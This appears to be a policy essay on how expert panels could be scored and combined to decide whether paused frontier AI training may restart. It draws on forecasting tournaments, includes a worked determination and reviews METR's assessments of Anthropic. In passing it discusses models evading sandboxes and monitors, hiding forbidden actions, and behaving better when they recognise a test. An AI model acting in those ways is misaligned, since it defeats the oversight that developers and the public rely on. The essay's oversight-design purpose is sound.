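|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished evaluation | In 1,000 runs of a named hacking test with internet access blocked, in how many did the model try to get around the block? | The developer and its evaluators | It already exists |
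| Later red-teaming (hired attackers look for failures) | Of 500 attempts to hide a forbidden action from the monitor, how many will the monitor miss? | Nobody | Within weeks |
| Replication of a safety result | A training method cut deceptive answers by 40 percentage points in one model. By how many points will it cut them in a second, named model? | Nobody | Within months |
| Incident count | How many of the monitor's most serious alerts in the next three months will staff confirm as real? | Nobody | After three months |

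Unpublished evaluation results are the quickest source of test questions, since the organizers can score the panel the same day. But the people who already know the results are often the best qualified to serve, so the organizers could ask each company's staff only about other companies' models. An outside body should choose the results, because a company could otherwise supply those its own experts are likely to predict correctly.

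Red-teaming results bear more directly on the decision to end a pause, since a restart is safe only if the monitors and sandboxes hold. The question has to specify how skilled the attackers are and how long they have, or the experts will be guessing about the attackers as much as about the monitor.

Experts could be scored on how well they predict whether safety findings will replicate. This tests whether they can tell strong safety evidence from weak, which a panel must do whenever a company presents its case for restarting. Someone would have to pay for the repeat experiments, and the original researchers should not answer questions about their own work.

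Incident counts are the closest match to a target question about how many escapes will follow a restart. But during a full pause the count may be zero because nothing is running, so the counts would have to come from training that continues or from deployed models. Public databases are a poor substitute for a company's own logs. Jackson and colleagues report that developers tend to publicize successes and not failures, that incident reports often omit which AI abilities were involved, and that damage estimates vary widely between sources.

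Existing forecasting projects could supply more questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a survey on benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and "uplift" (how much AI helps people do a task). Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions about losses from cybercrime and about when a major government will restrict the release of a model. Anyone can check the answers, but these questions are less closely related to whether a pause can end. Cybercrime losses, for example, depend on criminals and the police as well as on AI.

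*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy. If such a tournament included the four kinds of question above, a panel could have a track record before any pause began.

### How well experts have predicted AI progress

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares their forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled. Four of those 38 were about what AI could do, including how well it would score on benchmarks of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY).

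| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Participants in the same tournament overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not skeptical of all technology. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the formula either. Organizers should therefore run the trend formula on their seed questions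 too, because if it scores as well as the best experts, the questions are not measuring expertise.

In an earlier experiment, run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated benchmark results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated the results.

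More recent forecasts have been better in some respects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most of those with experience in AI were early in their careers, and the group as a whole expected rapid progress.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
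| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Forecasters made their largest benchmark error on hacking, the ability that led to the pauses of 2026. Some had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny.

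The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the danger from its models. The median forecaster put the chance of an increase at 60 percent for hacking, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. A fourth question, on persuasion, never got an answer because OpenAI dropped the category, so a seed question can become unanswerable when the company under review controls the measurement.

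*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, collecting monthly forecasts from 339 experts. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. This happened in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The result suggests that many of these experts expected slower progress, though one early success does not show that 60 percent was wrong.

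The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four fifths of the expected increase had already occurred.

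Small changes in wording can change what a forecast means. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) had drawn a 38 percent forecast from 230 people by late 2025. A second question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024), requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so his proof may not count under the second question.

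The Forecasting Research Institute misread one of its own questions when it announced that experts saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. An expert who expects 23 percent of the panel to choose it may still think it very unlikely that a majority will. The correction appears in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

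No group has consistently done best. AI specialists did better than superforecasters on benchmarks, while superforecasters did better than virologists on the laboratory trial described in the previous section. This is a good reason to score each expert instead of choosing a panel by profession.

### When twenty questions are worth eleven

The superforecasters' four misses on AI in the 2022 tournament may be little more than one mistake, because faster progress in language models probably contributed to all four results. If the results were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If they always happened together, that chance could be as high as 2.3 percent, the lowest probability in the table. Epoch AI notes that scores on the 2025 benchmarks also rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability.

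The classical model's calibration score treats every question as separate evidence. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 20 answers depend on whether one new training method works. If it does, every answer lands above an expert's median, and if it doesn't, every answer lands below. The expert correctly gives each outcome an even chance. But all 20 answers fall in the same bin either way, so her score is less than one in a million.

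Calleo measured the harm from milder dependence between questions by simulating experts whose stated probabilities were exactly right. When the questions were unrelated, about 5 percent or fewer of these experts scored below 0.05, as should happen. With the strongest dependence he tried, the share rose to 14 percent on 10 questions, 25 percent on 20 and 68 percent on 100. Adding questions made the error worse because the formula counted each one as independent evidence.

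His correction replaces the number of questions, N, with an effective number:

effective number = N / δ

Here δ, the design effect, measures how much dependence between questions increases the random variation in an expert's bin counts, and it is 1 for unrelated questions. Suppose an expert answers 20 questions and her four bins, from lowest to highest, contain 0, 5, 11 and 4 of the true answers. Her ordinary calibration score is 0.02, which fails a cut-off of 0.05. If the 20 questions count as only 11 unrelated ones, her score is 0.15 and she passes.

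Calleo found about the same in real panels. The 21 seed questions in a panel on political violence carried about as much information as 11 unrelated questions. The 18 in a panel on terrorism and conflict were equivalent to about 13, and the 20 in a panel on oil and economic growth to about 11. Many of the questions asked for the same kind of figure in different regions and years, much as an organizer might ask AI experts for one model's scores on a dozen benchmarks. These estimates are rough. Under other reasonable assumptions, the 21 questions were equivalent to between 8 and 15 unrelated ones.

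More questions of the same kind eventually stop helping. If every pair of answers has a correlation of at least ρ, measured by where the answers fall in the expert's distributions, then

effective number < 3.68 / ρ

The limit is about 15 if the minimum correlation is 0.25 and about 37 if it is 0.1, however many questions the organizers ask. An organizer who already has ten benchmark questions would therefore gain more from adding a few questions on replications or confirmed alerts than from adding another 50 on benchmarks.

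To estimate the dependence, Calleo records what each pair of questions has in common, such as the region, the period and the type of quantity. For AI, the organizers could record the developer, the model, the type of test and the month. The correction is then applied through a setting in existing software, which analysts used on Montserrat to count each question as a third of a question. Calleo gives a statistical basis for choosing the setting, so analysts don't have to pick whatever value produces acceptable weights.

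The correction doesn't separate a shared surprise from a shared bias. If 15 of 20 AI results come in above every expert's median, the experts may have missed one unforeseeable advance, or they may habitually underestimate progress. Calleo suggests using outside evidence, such as earlier results for the same quantities, to decide between these explanations. For AI benchmarks, the misses of 2021–23 and those in the 2022 tournament came from different sets of questions, so habitual underestimation is more plausible than a single surprise.

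Correcting the scores also did not improve the combined forecasts in Calleo's simulations, and sometimes made them slightly worse. The uncorrected scores were harsher, but they still reduced weight most for the experts who deserved less. The correction matters more when experts are excluded by a cut-off score. Related questions also affect cross-validation, because an expert who happened to foresee one surprise will do well both on the questions that set the weights and on the related ones held back. Calleo recommends keeping related questions on the same side of the split.

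### From test results to catastrophe

Even 20 unrelated questions would leave the hardest problem unsolved, which is deciding whose estimates of catastrophe to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same range of views, so giving the accurate ones moderately more weight would hardly have changed the group's estimate. This does not show that the accurate forecasters are wrong about catastrophe. The classical model, however, often gives nearly all the weight to one or two experts. If their views on catastrophe are unrelated to their scores, the panel's answer would depend on which views those one or two happened to hold.

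As with reactor accidents, waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens won't help much in scoring experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. If another panel said 3 percent by 2030, reaching that year without a catastrophe would hardly show which estimate was better.

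A good average record can also hide errors where they matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled forecasts, which generally matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The same doubt applies to AI systems that make forecasts. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) points out that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but researchers still need to learn how much their accuracy drops on other kinds of question.

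Scoring experts on AI is harder than scoring them on volcanoes in one respect, because a model may recognize a test and behave better during it. Suppose two experts correctly predict that a model will try to escape in 2 percent of test runs. One expects the same rate in real use, but the other expects 20 percent when nothing suggests a test. They get the same score, and no number of ordinary test results would show which of them is right about real use. An expert who distrusts the tests and therefore predicts too many failures in them would even have her judgments given less weight, although she might be right about the danger.

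The best reply is to ask experts how the model's behavior will differ between tests and real use. For example, before OpenAI published the hundredfold drop in its model's attacks under the public ChatGPT setup, it could have asked experts to predict the size of the drop. Evaluators could also ask how much the failure rate on the same task will change when obvious signs of a test are removed, or how the rate in the first three months of real use will compare with the rate in testing. These questions would distinguish the two experts if the model's behavior differs and the monitors can detect it. They would fail if the model also recognizes the disguised tests, or hides its behavior from the monitors in real use.

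Another part of the reply is to score as much of the path to disaster as possible. Suppose a panel with good scores on similar questions gives a 20 percent chance that an agent escapes within 90 days of a restart, and a 10 percent chance that the monitors then miss it for a day. Its members' estimates of the chance that an undetected escape would lead to the stated disaster range from 0.1 to 10 percent. Multiplying the three gives a total risk between 0.002 and 0.2 percent. If the risk limit is 0.1 percent, the decision depends on the third estimate, which no seed question has tested. The panel's good scores support the first two estimates but give no reason to prefer one expert's third estimate to another's.

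## How an auditable determination could be made, and how it could fail

Even if an authority has to rely on an estimate that no seed question can test, it can show outsiders which estimate it used, who gave it and how much the decision depended on it. None of the pauses of 2026 ended through the procedure below, which combines the parts that worked best in nuclear, volcanic and climate risk assessment.

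### From mandate to review

1. The authority publishes a mandate. It names the paused training, the people who will decide, the harm in question, the risk limit and the method for combining answers. The limit might be a 1 percent chance that, within 90 days of a restart, AI agents break into more than 100 computers outside the company.
2. Analysts write the target questions, specifying the model, the safeguards and the amount of training. They try the questions out on people who will not serve on the panel.
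3. An outside body chooses the panel from a standing list of qualified people, under published rules on conflicts of interest.
4. The developer, its critics and outside evaluators put their evidence into one file, which every panelist receives.
5. The analysts write at least 15 seed questions and mix them with the target questions.
6. Each panelist answers all the questions alone and writes down the reasons.
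7. The panelists discuss the answers to the target questions under code names. The developer's engineers explain the safeguards but give no probabilities.
8. Everyone answers the target questions again in private and explains any change.
9. The analysts score the panelists and combine their answers as the mandate prescribes.
10. The authority publishes the finding, the individual answers and its decision.
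11. The finding expires on a fixed date, or earlier if the company changes the model or the safeguards, or if a serious incident occurs.

The authority could finish the first three steps before any pause began and keep a stock of seed questions ready. The remaining steps might then take about three weeks, mostly spent reading and discussing the evidence. OpenAI restarted within a week of announcing its second pause, so companies would have to accept longer waits than they chose in 2026.

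### What an outsider needs in order to repeat it

| In the record | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the mandate and questions, with dates | See whether anyone changed the test after the answers came in |
| The list of candidates, the method of selection, each panelist's interests, and who refused or dropped out | Look for a stacked panel |
| An index of the evidence, marking what is public, what is secret and what the developer refused to provide | See what the panel did not know |
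| Both rounds of answers, with reasons | Tell persuasion from conformity |
| Seed questions, true answers and their sources | Recalculate the scores |
| The computer code and its settings, such as the cut-off and the treatment of missing answers | Reproduce the result exactly |
| The result with each panelist and each seed question left out | Find what drives it |
| The authority's decision and reasons | Compare them with the risk limit |

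METR already does part of this. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed public and nonpublic evidence separately. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also tried to mark each place where nonpublic evidence informed a conclusion.

If evidence is secret, the organizers can publish its hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash. If the evidence later becomes public, anyone can confirm that the panel saw the same file.

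### A worked determination

Suppose a company wants to restart a training run that it paused after an escape. The mandate sets the 1 percent limit in step 1. Six panelists have answered 20 seed questions, and each has estimated the probability of the stated harm. The cut-off for the calibration score is 0.05. All the figures are invented.

| Expert | True answers outside the 90% range | Calibration score | Information score | Performance weight | Probability of the harm |
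|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 20 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 65% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 4 of 20 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 28% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 6 of 20 | 0.063 | 1.42 | 7% | 4% |
| 4 | 7 of 20 | 0.02 | 1.60 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 8 of 20 | 0.006 | 1.90 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 | 2.30 | 0 | 0.2% |

performance weighting = 0.65 × 0.3% + 0.28 × 0.8% + 0.07 × 4% = 0.70%

equal weighting = (0.3% + 0.8% + 4% + 5% + 0.5% + 0.2%) / 6 = 1.8%

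The median is 0.65 percent. An authority that had not chosen its method in advance could therefore report a figure above or below the limit and describe the method as standard.

In this case the mandate requires both weighted results to be at or below 1 percent, so training stays paused. If only the performance-weighted result had to meet that threshold, training would restart. Which rule is right depends on how much worse a disaster would be than a delay, and that is not a mathematical question. But the company accepted the mandate's rule before anyone knew which experts would score well, so it cannot now demand the other one.

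The authority can also use the record to decide what to do next. Experts 3 and 4 both wrote that an agent could find old passwords on a shared server and use them to reach customers' computers. The other four believed that the company had canceled those passwords. The authority orders 200 simulated attacks through the server. Before the attacks begin, the panelists write down how each possible result would change their estimates. If no attack succeeds, Expert 3 would lower their estimate to 1 percent and Expert 4 to 1.5 percent, while the others would keep theirs. The combined estimate would then be 0.49 percent with performance weighting and 0.72 percent with equal weighting.

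No attack succeeds, and the panelists give those figures when they answer again in private, so training can restart. The mandate allows another determination only after new evidence of a kind the panel has named, so that the company can't keep asking for new votes until it gets the result it wants.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews in autumn 2026 came closer to an auditable determination than anything the companies published about their own restarts, but none of the reviews decided whether training could resume.

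*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a public reader would have thought.

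Both Anthropic and its reviewers stated their confidence mostly in words. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one of the main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it, two with the word "unlikely" and two with "somewhat unlikely". Suppose these mean 20 percent and 35 percent, and that each argument alone would move a reader from even odds to its figure. If the four are unrelated, the combined odds are

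(0.20/0.80)² × (0.35/0.65)² = 0.018

or a probability of about 1.8 percent. If all four depend on the same tests, they may justify nothing lower than 20 percent. A reader who has only the words cannot tell which is meant, and a 1 percent limit would rule out both.

Using elicitation, the organizers could have asked each reviewer for the probability of a stated harm from the July models, and then from a model able to complete tasks several times as long. The second question would have been more useful because a restart is supposed to produce more capable models. If the risk from the July models was low mainly because their abilities were limited, that finding is weak evidence about the risk from a more capable successor.

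METR had much better access for its second investigation, into how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free. The reviewers' central estimate was a speed-up of about 2 times, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3. One index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of it gave between 1.1 and 2.9.

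These figures are more informative than "low", but outsiders could not check the most important evidence behind them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers explained that they could publish their main conclusions freely despite Anthropic's redactions. They had negotiated the right to disclose that the company had removed important evidence, and they published a table of what they could and could not discuss. They also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust the reviewers' judgment of it.

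The redactions and the wording affected how a real threshold was reported. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The public version of the company's August report acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain assessment. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used figures in the private report to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator.

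METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Anthropic had written that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

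Stating a probability would have removed most of this ambiguity. Suppose a reviewer's median for the speed-up is 1.9 and her 95th percentile is 2.8. If her probability is spread evenly between those points, she sees a 40 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 2.8 and a 5 percent chance of a higher one, which makes a 45 percent chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" describes that belief poorly. If the policy had counted a 25 percent chance as a crossing, the same estimate would have triggered it.

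Some material for scoring the reviewers was also available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results. METR's staff could have made their own forecasts before reading Anthropic's, and both could have been compared with the actual results once the model was finished. Mowshowitz also reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He may not have been forecasting exactly the quantity that METR measured, which is why such forecasts need a precisely worded question.

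Anthropic had already surveyed its staff, but without much of this discipline. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) criticized the survey for its sample size, the detail and framing of its questions, and its calibration. A written protocol could have fixed most of those faults, but it would not have given the public any of the redacted evidence.

### Stacked panels and answers aimed at the limit

A company that cannot change the rules may try to choose the people who apply them. Suppose that 10 of 40 qualified specialists put the risk above the limit. If the company picks six of the other 30, the panel will unanimously support a restart, even if every member answers honestly. Drawing the six by lot is better, but it would still leave out all ten dissenters about 15 percent of the time. With 12 panelists, the chance of leaving them all out falls to about 1.5 percent. The organizers can also reserve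 seats for each specialty and for people the company's critics nominate.

The list of 40 may itself be biased, because many people who understand frontier training work for the companies or know people who do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks METR would fail the stricter legal test for accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end its access at will.

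The point about access is the strongest, because even a fully independent evaluator can do nothing if the company denies access. A law or contract could prevent that. Personal ties are harder to deal with, because excluding everyone with friends in the industry would also exclude much of the relevant knowledge. Organizers can let such people testify without voting, and can publish the result with and without panelists who have ties, but they cannot remove assumptions that the whole field shares.

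Panelists who know the limit can also give false answers to push the result above or below it. In the worked case, Expert 4 believed that the risk was 5 percent. If he had wanted a restart and written 0.1 percent, equal weighting would have given 0.98 percent instead of 1.8 percent. Both results would then have met the limit, and one false answer would have restarted training. A panelist who wants the pause to continue has even more power, because with six equally weighted answers and a 1 percent limit, a single answer above 6 percent blocks a restart.

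The organizers could drop the highest and lowest answers before averaging. Expert 4 could then claim 50 percent without changing the result, because the remaining four answers would still average 1.4 percent. But if he wrote 0.1 percent, the rule would discard his answer as the lowest and Expert 3's 4 percent as the highest, and the average would be 0.45 percent. Dropping extreme answers would stop him from exaggerating the risk but make it easier for him to hide it. It could also discard the answer of a lone engineer who knew about a real flaw.

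Splitting the question works better. If panelists separately estimate the chance of an escape, the chance that the monitors miss it and the chance that it causes the stated harm, a panelist who picks an answer to fit the limit has to misstate at least one estimate and give written reasons that the others can attack. The organizers can also score the estimates for steps they observe after a restart and use those scores for the next panel. A clever panelist can still work out which estimates multiply to the desired answer, and later scores deter only people who hope to serve again.

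Hiding the risk limit until the experts have answered would make it harder for them to tailor their answers to it. The authority could deposit the limit with an outside body beforehand so that nobody could change it. But the public could not then debate the limit first, and this drawback seems to outweigh the benefit because the public bears the risk.

### Evidence that the panel or the public cannot see

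In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a more basic problem than redaction. She thinks AI companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify, and that the field mainly needs far more concrete evidence. If she is right, a panel that only reviews a company's file will have very little evidence to assess. The panel therefore needs the power and budget to order tests, like the 200 attacks in the worked case.

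The process also needs protection against selective disclosure. A senior manager could sign a statement that the evidence file is complete, with penalties if the statement is false. If the company refuses a request for evidence, the panelists could give two estimates, one assuming the missing evidence is reassuring and one assuming it is bad, and the authority could use the second. That gives an honest company a reason to share its evidence. Staff interviews, whistleblower protection and legal powers would also help. Mowshowitz repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

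None of these powers helps if the panel doesn't know what to request. The OpenAI leaders who restarted the hacking tests in July 2026 were not hiding the evidence from May, but they did not know what it meant.

Secrecy from the public is sometimes justified. Anthropic says it withholds some information because it would help malicious actors and some because it is commercially sensitive. It described its redactions to METR's assessment as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which would be harmful if development is already too fast. But Cotra points out that published evidence lets outsiders evaluate the evaluators. Without it, they can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one if both publish the same verdict.

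Jackson and colleagues favor tiered disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of information. A panel could tell the public more by answering twice, first from the public evidence and then from the full file, and publishing both estimates. If the combined risk estimate rose from 0.6 to 1.8 percent, the public would learn that the secret evidence pointed to greater risk, and roughly how much greater, without seeing any technical details. A second team cleared to see the file could then repeat the calculation and challenge the reasons. However, the first answers may anchor the second, and outsiders still can't judge whether the evidence justified so large a change.

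### Figures more precise than the knowledge behind them

The worked case's result of 0.70 percent depends heavily on two experts, even though it looks like a measurement. Without Expert 1, the result would be 1.4 percent. Expert 3 has only 7 percent of the weight but contributes two fifths of the estimated risk. If she had missed one more seed question, she would have fallen below the cut-off, and the result would have been 0.45 percent.

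Seed questions also test the wrong part of the distribution, because an expert's 5th and 95th percentiles reveal little about how well she judges a 1 percent chance. Suppose the events she rates at 1 percent happen 3 percent of the time. Even if she is tested on 100 such events, there is about a one in five chance that no more than one will occur, which would make her look accurate.

One remedy is to publish a band instead of a single number. Jackson and colleagues describe an AI risk assessment method that gives bands and records the assumptions behind them. But a band from 0.1 to 1 percent still ends exactly at the limit, so the decision can depend just as much on a small difference.

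A stability rule would deal with this more directly. The mandate could require both results to stay within the limit when the analysts leave out any one panelist. In the worked case, the first result fails this test, while the result after the simulated attacks passes because it reaches at most 0.84 percent. If either result fails, the authority would publish "no determination" and keep the pause until the next review. But under this rule, anyone who wants a long pause benefits from disagreement, so the authority may eventually have to decide openly without a reliable estimate.

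Stability tests also miss anything the whole panel has left out. Jackson and colleagues note that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance, which suits a reactor better than an AI agent working in open-ended settings. Panelists should therefore give a separate probability for harm through a route nobody has listed. That number will be a guess, but stating it separately lets readers see how much it contributes to the finding.

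### A panel that rival states could accept

A company or a national regulator could convene a panel for one country's laboratories. If the United States and China paused together, each would want assurance that the other's experts were not favoring their own country. The country that was behind might prefer a long pause, while the leading country might prefer to restart early.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, and a technical body to coordinate the restrictions and their verification. The agreement would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The technical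 body could run the expert elicitation, and the council could set the risk limit and decide whether to end the pause.

The parties could change those thresholds later, so a restart could happen in stages. The council could ask the panel about raising the upper threshold tenfold, then wait for evidence before considering another increase. Scher and colleagues warn that as algorithms improve, the same amount of computation produces more capable models. The target question would therefore have to specify the models' expected abilities as well as the amount of computation.

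The draft also allows each of the two powers to verify compliance independently. Similarly, each country could run its own expert panel on the same questions, as the American and European ice-sheet workshops did, and training would resume only if both panels' results met the limit. Suppose each panel wrongly approves a dangerous restart 20 percent of the time and wrongly refuses a safe one equally often. If their errors are unrelated, both approve a dangerous restart only 4 percent of the time, but at least one refuses a safe restart 36 percent of the time. In practice, shared research would make their errors related, so both would approve a dangerous restart more than 4 percent of the time.

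Existing international bodies have broader membership but much less authority. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio (2026), has an advisory panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, including China. The panel gives only technical feedback and does not endorse policies. The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence without prescribing policy. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026, so the panel's findings would be hard to make binding on American companies.

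Either body could still maintain the list of qualified experts and a public stock of questions, which would help both governments without taking a decision away from them. Sharing evidence would be harder, because American companies will not give Chinese panelists the details of their training, and Chinese companies have the same reason to refuse. Each panel could see its own country's full files but only the results of agreed tests from the other country. Neither panel could then fully audit the other's finding.

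The two governments could begin with models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) are already public. Both expert panels could predict how often such a model will try to leave a sandbox or get past a monitor, and each government could run the test itself. Neither would have to reveal secrets, and both would have scores for their experts' predictions before they needed to agree on a restart.
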